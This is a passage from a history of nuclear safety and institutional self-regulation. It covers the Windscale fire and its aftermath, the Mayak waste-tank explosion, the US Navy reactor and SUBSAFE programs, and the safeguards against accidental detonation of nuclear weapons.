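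Early on October 10, when the core should have been cooling, the temperature at one thermocouple was still rising, and it reached about 400°C. The operators sped up the fans, but uranium was burning, and the extra air made it burn faster. When detectors in the chimney registered radioactivity, the staff attributed it to a burst fuel can, since cans had burst before. The scanner they might have used to check the fuel remotely had jammed. Tom Hughes, the reactor manager's deputy, went to the front of the pile with a colleague, pulled out an inspection plug and saw fuel glowing red. The fire had probably been burning for almost two days.

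The staff pushed undamaged fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak. They tried to push the burning cans out with scaffolding poles, but the cans would not move and the poles came back red hot. Carbon dioxide from the new reactors next door had no effect. By 1:30 a.m. on October 11, about 11 tons of uranium were burning. Tom Tuohy, the manager who led the firefighting, suggested water, although water on molten metal can produce hydrogen, and a hydrogen explosion could have torn the building open. They turned on the hoses at 8:55 a.m. Water alone did not put the fire out, so Tuohy sent everyone except the fire chief out of the building and shut off the air. He climbed to the top of the reactor several times to watch the flames die down. Water ran through the reactor for another day, until the reactor was cold.

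The plant's general manager made these decisions with a production director from headquarters who happened to be visiting. According to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's account in Hansard (1957), the official record of debates in Parliament, the plant told the county's chief constable shortly after midnight on October 11 that there might be an emergency, and later that morning that none would arise. In *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, Garland and Wakeford (2007) estimate that the main release began at 3 or 4 p.m. on October 10 and continued until noon the next day. It had two peaks of about equal size, the second between roughly 6 and 10:30 in the morning. The police therefore heard of the danger some eight hours after the main release began.

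The plant handled the milk much better. Unlike the planners of Hanford's Green Run, British scientists in 1957 knew that iodine-131 reaches people mainly through milk, and they immediately measured it there. On October 12 the authorities began stopping deliveries from nearby farms, and later extended the ban to about 500 square kilometers. The limit of 3,700 becquerels per liter was meant to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligray (20 rads). McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024) report in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I released during the Windscale nuclear reactor accident* that the ban lasted about six weeks in the worst area and that about three million liters of milk went down the drains.

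The milk ban reduced exposure without ending it. Scientists measured the thyroids of 125 people living downwind, including 29 children. A typical child received a few rads, but the highest dose was 16, and a later analysis estimated that some unmeasured children could have received up to 36. The same analysis estimated that a fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose in the part of Cumbria near the plant. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that had run Britain's nuclear program since 1954, accepted responsibility for compensation. Batten (2011) notes that newspapers and historians have given little attention to the payments to farmers. These payments were important to the ban because farmers who would lose income by reporting their milk have a reason to keep selling it.

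### How much escaped and how many people it harmed

Early estimates put the iodine-131 release at about 20,000 curies. Because the pile's instruments had recorded little useful data, later researchers had to work backward from wind records and measurements of air, grass and milk. Garland and Wakeford concluded that the plume had spread farther east than earlier assessments allowed. Their estimate, as McNally and colleagues give it, is 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies, roughly a fifteenth of what Hanford released. They think it is accurate to within a factor of two, so the true figure could be between 24,000 and 97,000 curies. The original estimate falls below that range.

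The fire also released polonium-210, which the piles made for the triggers of atomic bombs and which is dangerous mainly when inhaled. In the early 1980s the National Radiological Protection Board, a government agency, calculated the fire's likely effects on the whole population without counting the polonium, and began revising its work only after press reports pointed out the omission. According to Hansard (1983), a minister told Parliament that the release had been public knowledge since 1958. His answer suggests something less deliberate than the cover-up critics have alleged, although the information was not public in a very useful sense if the government's own radiation experts had overlooked it.

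Estimates of harm rose with estimates of the release. The revised 1983 calculation gave 33 cancer deaths, and a 1988 government report gave about 100 deaths and 90 non-fatal cancers. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says the 2007 study implied raising the total from 200 cases to 240. These figures come from multiplying very small doses by a very large number of people, assuming that risk stays proportional to dose however small the dose. The board's information sheet *Radiological Consequences of the 1957 Windscale Fire* estimates that the fire raised the most exposed person's chance of dying of cancer by 6 in a million a year. The normal chance is about 1 in 300 a year, or 3,300 in a million, so no survey of death rates could detect the difference.

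Thyroid cancer in children is a better test because it is rare. Earlier calculations implied about 60 extra cases across Europe, around eight of them in the affected parts of Cumbria. McNally and colleagues traced 56,086 people born in the county from 1950 to 1958 and compared those from the more contaminated areas with the rest. At the rate found elsewhere in Cumbria, the contaminated areas would have had about seven cases between 1981 and 2020, but they had five. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough that there could still have been about four extra cases, and the count leaves out any cancer diagnosed in the first 23 years after the fire. The result makes a large effect unlikely but does not show whether the prediction of about eight extra cases was right.

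The men who fought the fire or cleaned up afterward were exposed more directly. Tuohy, who looked straight into the burning core, lived to 90. McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues, in *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, followed 470 of the men for fifty years. They found more deaths from circulatory disease than expected, but no lasting harm they could trace to the fire.

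### The Penney report and Macmillan's summary

The Atomic Energy Authority appointed the committee of inquiry and received its report. The committee's chairman, Sir William Penney, had led the design of Britain's first atomic bomb, so the review was in-house but very senior. The committee met from October 17 to 25 and reported on October 26. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating on October 8, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. It praised the staff's response to the fire as "prompt and efficient" and thought it very unlikely that anyone's health had been harmed. But it severely criticized the Authority's technical and organizational failings, and called for clearer responsibility for health and safety and better-defined limits on radiation doses.

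Macmillan did not publish the report. On November 8 he presented Parliament with a White Paper containing what he called "a less technical version" of it, written by Penney's committee (Hansard, 1957). The White Paper also included the committee's account of how the plant had protected workers and the public, with comments from an independent panel of the Medical Research Council. Four weeks after the authorities had begun pouring away milk, Macmillan told the House of Commons that there was no evidence of significant harm to "any person, animal or property".

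Macmillan withheld the original mainly for diplomatic reasons, not to protect technical detail. Britain was then trying to persuade the United States to resume nuclear cooperation. Richard Wakeford, who edited the journal that reprinted the report in 2017, told Davies that Macmillan feared the failings it identified could jeopardize those talks. The two governments reached an agreement in 1958. The report became public in January 1988, according to the journal's record of *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* (2017).

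The White Paper was not a fabrication. Penney's committee wrote the summary itself, and Macmillan acknowledged "deficiencies in organisation". Asked in a film interview whether man or gear had failed, Penney said "It was both" and mentioned an error of judgment (Reuters, 1957). However, the public mostly heard that operators had made a mistake during routine maintenance. Tuohy later called the officials who had blamed his men "a shower of bastards". Macmillan told Parliament that no special work for military purposes was under way at the time of the release. This was true of the Wigner release itself, but he did not mention the flammable tritium cartridges or the staff who had objected to them.

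Labour MP Harold Davies asked for a completely independent scientific committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that one difficulty was that all the real experts were, in one way or another, employed under the Authority. The staff of the American Joint Committee had made a similar objection when they advised against splitting the AEC. Macmillan's description of Britain in 1957 was fair, but the Medical Research Council panel, which he had requested himself, shows that outsiders could judge at least part of the work.

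### The Fleck committees and the inspectorate

Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead three committees on the Authority's organization, health and safety, and the technical lessons. Fleck knew how to run a large and dangerous industry, but he had to rely on the Authority's own experts for the reactor physics. Macmillan would not promise to publish the findings when he announced the committees, but by late January 1958 the report on organization was published as a command paper (Hansard, 1958). That July, ministers told Parliament that the Authority was strengthening its Safety Branch on Fleck's advice and that the government was preparing a law on licensing and inspection, according to another entry in Hansard (1958).

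The result was the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959, which required companies to obtain a license before building or running a reactor and let government inspectors attach conditions to the license and enforce them. Hansard (1960) records that ministers also appointed a Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee under Fleck to advise them on these powers. The Act gave Britain a nuclear regulator separate from the producer about fifteen years before the United States had one.

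But the Act did not require the Atomic Energy Authority to hold a license, so the new inspectors had no power over Windscale, whose fire had led to the law, or over Aldermaston, where the Authority designed nuclear weapons. They regulated the commercial power stations, where, Macmillan had assured Parliament, an accident of this kind could not happen. Windscale came under licensing only in 1971, when it passed to a state-owned fuel company, and Aldermaston in 1997. Britain thus left its weapons plants to regulate themselves, as Congress would in the United States in 1974.

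### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak stored liquid waste from plutonium production in underground steel tanks that needed constant cooling because radioactive decay heated the waste. In 1957 the cooling of one tank failed. The liquid evaporated, leaving dry salts that exploded on September 29 and threw the tank's contents into the air. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth from citizens of Ozyorsk* puts the release at about 740 petabecquerels, or 20 million curies. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) gives a tenth of that. The smaller figure probably covers only the plume, which carried away about a tenth of the material, while the rest fell close to the tank.

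Even the smaller figure, 2 million curies, is about forty times the iodine release at Windscale. The comparison understates the difference in one respect, because the Mayak cloud also contained strontium-90, which has a half-life of 29 years and settles in bone. The cloud contaminated a strip of land stretching about 300 kilometers northeast. Throwing away milk for six weeks would not have been enough, and the Soviet authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people.

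Officials evacuated the villages slowly. People in the worst-hit villages left within ten days, after receiving an estimated 65 to 130 rads from radiation outside the body. The upper figure is about a quarter of the dose that killed Harry Daghlian, though the villagers received it over days rather than in an instant. People 35 to 55 kilometers from the tank stayed for up to 250 days and received 5 to 27 rads. By most accounts, officials did not tell the villagers why they had to leave. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on public maps, because the plant's own town was closed and left off them.

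Mayak also secretly discharged waste into the Techa River, which may have done more harm than the explosion. Between 1949 and 1959, according to Shishkina and colleagues, the plant released about 2.7 million curies of liquid waste into the river, more than the explosion sent downwind. In 1950, 41 villages with 23,500 inhabitants lay downstream, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents Close to the "Mayak" PA Facilities, Russia*. As at Hanford, the plant exposed many people through its ordinary operations.

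The Soviet government could keep outsiders from visiting the area but could not hide every trace of the accident. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist*, apparently assuming that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish". Medvedev then worked through published Soviet studies of strontium in lakes, plants and fish. The studies did not identify the source of the contamination, but its extent was hard to explain without a very large accident. Scientists at Oak Ridge later reached much the same conclusion.

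The CIA had reports from about 1959 of an accident near Kyshtym, which it released in the late 1970s after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports were secondhand and inconsistent, so the agency probably could not have given a reliable account of the cause. Critics suspected that it had stayed quiet to protect the American nuclear industry, although it would also have wanted to protect its sources. Its secrecy helped the Soviet Union keep the accident hidden from Americans. People living near Hanford, which stored similar waste in tanks, might have wanted to know that such a tank could explode.

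### Who could learn from the accidents

Secrecy seems to have done little to stop people inside the Atomic Energy Authority from learning from the fire. The Authority's leaders had Penney's full findings within about two weeks. They shut down the undamaged pile as well, and nobody in Britain built another air-cooled reactor. But when Parliament passed the 1959 Act, which exempted the Authority from licensing, its members had not read Penney's full report. That report was the most critical of how the Authority was organized and contained the best evidence on whether it should go on inspecting itself. Members did have Fleck's report on the Authority's organization, so the loss was only partial, and they might have kept the exemption anyway.

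It is harder to tell what Soviet engineers learned, because little of their discussion became public. The record at Mayak is discouraging. In April 1967, wind picked up radioactive sediment from the partly dried-out shore of Lake Karachay, where the plant had also put waste, and spread it over 1,800 square kilometers. Scientists elsewhere had even less chance to learn. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how Cold War tensions hindered scientific collaboration until the political changes of the early 1990s. The region was one of the best places in the world to study long-term exposure to strontium, and foreign researchers had lost more than thirty years in which they could have measured people's doses directly.

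Evidence could also go unused after it was published. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation carried out after the Fukushima nuclear accident* argues that Windscale was perhaps the closest precedent for the contamination Japan faced in 2011. Both accidents left radioactive cesium on the land, and Britain had chosen not to clean up the Cumbrian countryside. Yet even technical experts in Japan knew little about Windscale, although the Penney report had been public for 23 years.

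## Reactor safety in the United States Navy

Hanford and Windscale inspected themselves, with poor results for the people living nearby. The US Navy's reactor program also inspects itself and keeps its designs secret, but its safety record is much better. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident, although its crews live close to the reactors for months at a time. It is probably the best evidence that people can run a dangerous classified program safely, though much of that evidence comes from the program itself.

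### One office, from design to disposal

After the war the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer, to Oak Ridge to learn reactor technology. In 1948 it put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch, and he soon held a parallel post at the Atomic Energy Commission. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Rickover stayed in charge for more than 33 years, until 1982.

Rickover's office, now called Naval Reactors, is responsible for every naval reactor from research and design to disposal, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). It also sets the radiation rules and trains the operators, and its headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions. This looks like the AEC's old conflict of interest, except that one identifiable person is responsible for a reactor throughout its life. Rickover argued that nobody is really responsible unless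 you can point to the person at fault when something goes wrong.

That only works if the person stays long enough to face the consequences. On February 1, 1982, as Rickover retired, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which preserved the office's powers and gave its director an eight-year term. Congress made the order binding in 1984 and later wrote it into permanent law. Two of Rickover's successors, Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald, each served about eight years, but John Richardson left after three, in 2015, to become the Navy's top officer. The law encourages long tenure but doesn't guarantee it.

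The director also helps choose the people who run the reactors. In his third year as director, Admiral William Houston told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a practice that dates back to Rickover (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). New operators spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training at a working reactor. They must qualify on that reactor before they join a ship, then qualify again on board. Officers must also pass an examination set by headquarters to become engineering officers, and future captains take a course there before they get a command. Rickover wanted operators to understand the reasons for what they did, the same point Feynman had made to the colonel at Oak Ridge.

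*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) describes the checks at the shipyards. The Department of Energy assigns each yard a representative who reports to the director of Naval Reactors, so a yard manager who is behind schedule cannot keep bad news from headquarters. At least one of the representative's assistants audits radiation controls full-time. The technicians who monitor radioactive work are "authorized and required" to stop anyone whose work could lead to a deficiency, whereas nobody used that kind of authority to stop Louis Slotin at Los Alamos. The program defines a deficiency as anything involving radiation that could have been done better.

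### The record

At the end of 2024 the program was operating 97 reactors, and its ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power. More recently, *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, from the military's news service DVIDS, reports 273 reactors operated since the program began and over 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* puts the distance traveled at more than 179 million miles.

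An absence of accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because serious reactor accidents are rare everywhere. American commercial plants have operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one major core meltdown, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have expected one or two meltdowns by now, with about a one-in-five chance of having none. The comparison is rough because naval reactors are smaller and run differently. The Navy's record is consistent with unusually safe management, but luck may also have contributed.

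The radiation doses are better evidence, because the program measures them for tens of thousands of people every year. In 2025 the people it monitored received about 340 rem in total, according to Mueller and colleagues. Harry Daghlian received more than that in one night at Los Alamos. The 2025 total was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships. Average doses were below a hundredth of a rem, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted its limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit.

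Since 1971, the Navy's nuclear-powered ships and their bases have together released less than 0.002 curie a year of long-lived gamma-emitting material within 12 miles of shore, according to Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*. Farther out, releases have been at most 0.4 curie a year since 1973. These figures leave out tritium and carbon-14, which give off much weaker radiation. The program puts these at less than 200 curies of tritium and less than 100 of carbon-14 a year, and says it releases nearly all the tritium far out at sea. In 2025 it tested 1,306 samples of harbor sediment for cobalt-60, the main radioactive material that its reactors leave behind, and detected none.

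### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. The spray would have short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself upward. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

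The shipyard had warning of bad pipe joints on the *Thresher*. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found 14 percent substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The inspectors had enough access to find the problem, but nobody used their results to keep the submarine in port.

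Naval Reactors was not responsible for most of the submarine's piping, and it doesn't count the loss as a reactor accident. Samples taken near the wreck as late as 1998 showed no sign that the reactor fuel had leaked, according to Mueller and colleagues. But the shutdown, a precaution to protect the reactor, may have deprived the crew of their best chance of reaching the surface. The Navy later introduced a faster way to restart a reactor.

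In December 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program covering the submarine parts that keep the sea out or help the submarine recover from flooding. The Navy requires documentary proof that workers used the right material for each part and installed and tested it correctly. It certifies a submarine only when these records are complete, and the manager responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive the requirements alone.

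Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. The only submarine it has lost at sea since 1963 is the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The cause remains disputed, but the Navy had not certified the *Scorpion* and had postponed some of the SUBSAFE work to return it to service sooner.

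This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since the early losses include primitive boats and wartime accidents. Between the end of the Second World War and the end of 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. One burned and another sank after a collision, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963. SUBSAFE probably explains a good part of the improvement, along with better designs and training. In 2005 the submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

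The Navy announced the loss of the *Thresher* almost immediately, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings and published much of the testimony in 1965. Most of the inquiry's records stayed secret until James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them. A judge ordered their release in 2020, 57 years after the sinking. The Navy learned from the accident quickly, but outsiders waited about as long for the full record as they did for many of Hanford's records.

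### What the *Columbia* investigators admired

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's organization had contributed as much as the foam. The board cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as examples for NASA to follow.

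The board's main point was about who decides when a requirement no longer applies. At NASA, the managers responsible for the shuttle's budget and schedule could also approve exceptions to its technical requirements. These managers had come to accept foam strikes because earlier ones had not caused a disaster, and worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. In SUBSAFE, a separate technical authority controls the requirements. The board recommended that NASA set up a similar independent authority.

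The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also praised how Naval Reactors handled disagreement. The program's leaders encouraged minority opinions, and when nobody dissented, they expected managers to supply the criticism themselves. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 of its people on the mistakes behind the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, some of which NASA repeated before the *Columbia* accident.

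The board was independent of the Navy, so its praise is more credible than the program's praise of itself. But it was investigating NASA and did not audit naval reactors, and its description of the Navy seems to rest mainly on what Navy officials told it. Its comparison is therefore good evidence about the Navy's rules but weaker evidence about how consistently people follow them.

### Why the program has done well

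One explanation is that the technology tolerates errors well. Nearly all American naval reactors use pressurized water as a coolant, and the program describes them as small, relatively simple and inherently stable. Rickover tried liquid metal coolant in the submarine *Seawolf*, then abandoned it after finding that water worked better in ships. Each new design has since built on many earlier ones, whereas the Castle Bravo designers used a fuel they had barely tested.

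Other organizations had serious accidents with broadly similar reactors, however. In 1961 a small water-cooled reactor that the US Army had developed exploded in Idaho, killing three men. The Soviet navy also used pressurized-water reactors and worked in secret. Eight men died of radiation sickness after a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its cooling in 1961, and ten died when a reactor exploded during refueling in 1985. The Soviet program was more rushed and had poorer equipment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of management, but it suggests that the type of reactor alone does not explain the US Navy's safety record.

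Long tenure probably helped, since a director who expects to stay eight years will live with the results of many of his own decisions. But it can also make a director hard to overrule. In July 1981 Rickover, then 81, personally directed a test on the new submarine *La Jolla*, which briefly went out of control and sank deeper than planned. Nobody on board was in a good position to overrule him. The eight-year term looks like a reasonable compromise between a director who leaves too soon and one whom people no longer dare to contradict.

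Feedback is the explanation that best distinguishes the Navy from the weapons plants. Naval reactors run every day, and their operators would be the first to suffer from a mistake. Since 1957 the program has sent used fuel to Idaho for examination. Houston explains that engineers compare how the cores performed with what the designers predicted. At Hanford, by contrast, a family drinking contaminated milk had no way to tell the plant's managers that anything was wrong. But feedback is useful only if somebody acts on it, as the tests on the *Thresher*'s joints showed.

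### How much outsiders can check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval reactor designs, as does its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts about the Lake Erie reactor the AEC overruled. The reviewers have clearances and can raise objections, but they cannot refuse a license because the Navy does not need one. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no jurisdiction over the program, and the power to stop work stays inside the Navy.

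Some other outsiders have examined the program closely. Mueller and colleagues cite a 1983 study by the federal occupational health institute, which judged the chance of unreported accidents at one shipyard "extremely small". They also cite a 14-month GAO review, which concluded in 1991 that the program's laboratories were measuring and reporting radiation doses accurately. According to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, the White House budget office gave the program its highest rating, "Effective", in the 2000s. States still monitor the harbors, but the Environmental Protection Agency's most recent harbor surveys date from 2005.

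Outsiders would probably have noticed a large accident. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and a damaged reactor core in a harbor would leave iodine and cesium that any competent laboratory could identify. The program's most important claim, that it has had no such accident, is therefore one of the hardest to fake. Small failures are easier to miss, even for the Navy. In 2008 it told Japan that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water, possibly for two years, in amounts far too small to hurt anyone.

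Other failures also lasted for years. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors over cheating on qualification tests at its reactor training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for about seven years. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarines over several decades. SUBSAFE depends on records like the ones the metallurgist falsified. No submarine is known to have been lost as a result of the false tests, perhaps because the designers had allowed a wide margin of strength.

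The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program also decides how to present its own history. It has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiation "incident" to include smaller mistakes. This is good practice, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it makes incident counts useless for measuring progress. They instead use a federal standard that has not changed, a dose of 10 rem or more to one person, and the program has never had a dose that high. Their report mentions one study of a limited group that found slightly more leukemia at higher doses. The program's public overview lists four larger studies that found no link but does not mention that one.

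Since 2023 the program has also left new claims by veterans out of its table of radiation injuries. Veterans filed 1,640 of these claims in 2025 and won 128. The table, which covers the program's whole earlier history, lists 73 successful claims. The Navy considers all of these awards unjustified. It is probably right about most of them, since 89 percent of the new claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. By the program's estimate, 1 rem raises a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent, so radiation would cause about one in 500 cancer deaths among people with that dose. The program disclosed the omitted numbers in a footnote, but it still left another agency's judgments that it disagreed with out of its main table.

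## Preventing accidental nuclear detonations of weapons

Unlike naval reactors, which run every day, a nuclear weapon may sit unused for decades, so engineers can learn how it would behave in a plane crash or a fire only from calculations, tests on its parts and actual accidents. In 1974 Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, warned officials that they could no longer presume the older bombs were safe. Sandia's engineers came to worry most about one weapon, which the Defense Department kept on alert bombers until 1990.

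### What can go wrong in a crash or a fire

To start a nuclear explosion, a weapon's detonators set off a shell of ordinary high explosive at several points at once. The blast squeezes a plutonium core evenly until it is dense enough for a fast chain reaction. Stray electricity could cause an accidental nuclear explosion by firing all the detonators together. Fire or impact could also set off the explosive at a single point. The uneven blast would normally not compress the core enough, but some designs might still release nuclear energy. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation at any single point produces almost no nuclear yield.

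Even a one-point-safe weapon can scatter its plutonium. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists, estimates that if the explosive in one weapon detonated, plutonium dust fine enough to inhale could contaminate about 100 square kilometers. If the weapon only burned, it would contaminate about one square kilometer, mostly with larger particles.

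Insensitive high explosive, which the United States began putting into weapons in 1979, is much harder to set off by accident. According to the same report, conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or more. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a weapon that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful.

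The earliest bombs carried less risk of accidental nuclear detonation because crews could keep the nuclear material in a separate capsule until they needed it. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) begin *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* with these "separables". In the late 1950s designers began sealing the plutonium inside the explosive. The new weapons were quicker to use, but if a bomber crashed with one on board, the weapon was already complete. Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that the weapons program learned from accidents, incidents and tests that it needed a robust approach to safety.

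### Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified documents, published Sandia's reports on the accident. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, but a switch the crew controlled was still set to "safe". A later Sandia evaluation concluded that only this switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier.

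On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with a refueling plane over Palomares, Spain, and lost four hydrogen bombs. One landed by parachute with little damage, and the Navy recovered another from the sea. The other two hit the ground at roughly 220 and 150 miles an hour, and their conventional explosive detonated and scattered plutonium over several hundred acres. Insensitive explosive would probably have prevented this, since it needs an impact of 1,200 miles an hour to detonate.

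Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 with a fire on board crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. As at Palomares, the explosions scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. The Air Force then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, which probably reduced the danger more than any new safety device could have.

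In September 1980, a technician dropped a wrench socket into a Titan II missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, and it punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead's explosive did not detonate. Eric Schlosser built his book *Command and Control* (2013) around this accident. Three days before the Damascus accident, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with nuclear weapons on board, and a strong wind blew the flames away from them.

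### What one in a million means

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Defense Department dealt with the AEC on weapons, set numerical limits on accidental detonation. Before it receives the signal to arm, a warhead must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating over its lifetime in normal storage and handling. In an accident the limit is one in a million. In April he added a limit for one-point safety. If a warhead's explosive detonates at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must be at most one in a million, and designers must meet this limit without relying on a removable safety device.

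Nobody can confirm such low probabilities by counting accidents. Being 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosives in six bombs detonated without producing a nuclear yield. Even if each detonation had a one-in-ten chance of producing a nuclear yield, the chance that none of the six would do so was about 53 percent.

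Sandia's engineers instead looked for independent safeguards whose failure rates they could multiply. In the design they developed by 1972, a metal barrier isolates the parts that fire the weapon from outside electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a particular coded signal from the operator, and the other closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as a bomb's spin. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part the weapon needs to fire, such as a capacitor. If the weapon burns, heat destroys the weak link before the strong links fail, so the weapon can no longer fire.

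Tests and analysis suggested that each strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both fail in fewer than one in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But suppose that in one of every hundred accidents that defeat one link, the same fire or blow also defeats the other. The chance that both fail is then one in 100,000, ten times the limit, although each link is as reliable as before. The claim therefore depends on engineers having thought of every way one event could defeat both links. The three physicists wrote that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon met the standard. They recommended searching for the largest remaining dangers and removing them.

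The limits on one-point safety also depended on models. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate detonations in three dimensions. The results showed that the older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading, and that some weapons carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than previously estimated. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, traces the problem to nuclear artillery shells, whose narrow shape made them harder to design safely. As with Castle Bravo, experts had calculated carefully with a model that left out something important.

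The limit covers a detonation that begins at one point, but an accident might be more complicated. Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that designed the nuclear parts, warned in 1975 that "there may be a problem" with one exploding weapon setting off others stored beside it. The Walske limits also did not cover the scattering of plutonium, which still had no numerical standard in 1990.

Despite these gaps, the criteria gave safety engineers a standard to which they could hold the armed services. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a 1972 meeting about the Army's new antimissile system. The Army's safety committee had judged the design unsafe in accidents, and the project office appealed to Walske, presenting a weaker limit than the one he had set. Walske asked whether the design could meet even this weaker limit. Stevens, who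 attended, answered that electrical hardware was unpredictable in a crash or a fire. The Army's estimate had come from a computer program that covered only normal conditions.

Walske ordered a new study, and a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could burn out a safety switch and trigger the circuits that launched one of the missiles. The Army fixed what it could in time and, to avoid the remaining dangers, agreed not to connect the warhead until workers were about to lower the finished missile into its silo.

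### Peurifoy's campaign

According to PBS's *The Accident Report*, William Stevens was the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, and Bob Peurifoy, an engineer who joined Sandia in 1952, became the lab's leading advocate for weapon safety. Stevens's history is the fullest inside account of the dispute. He was Peurifoy's ally and admits that people could interpret the events differently, so his judgments of their opponents call for some caution. The dates and letters he cites are more reliable.

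By the end of 1973 Peurifoy had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the older bombs needed the new safety system. The first resistance came from his own laboratory. A colleague presented the plan to Sandia's top managers on February 1, 1974, and they rejected it. Two vice presidents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. The last two arguments were reasonable if the replacements arrived soon.

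Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took it to the AEC anyway. After a meeting with its weapons chief produced no result, Fowler sent a formal warning letter on November 15, 1974. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replacing four more. He also recommended that, until then, officials tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

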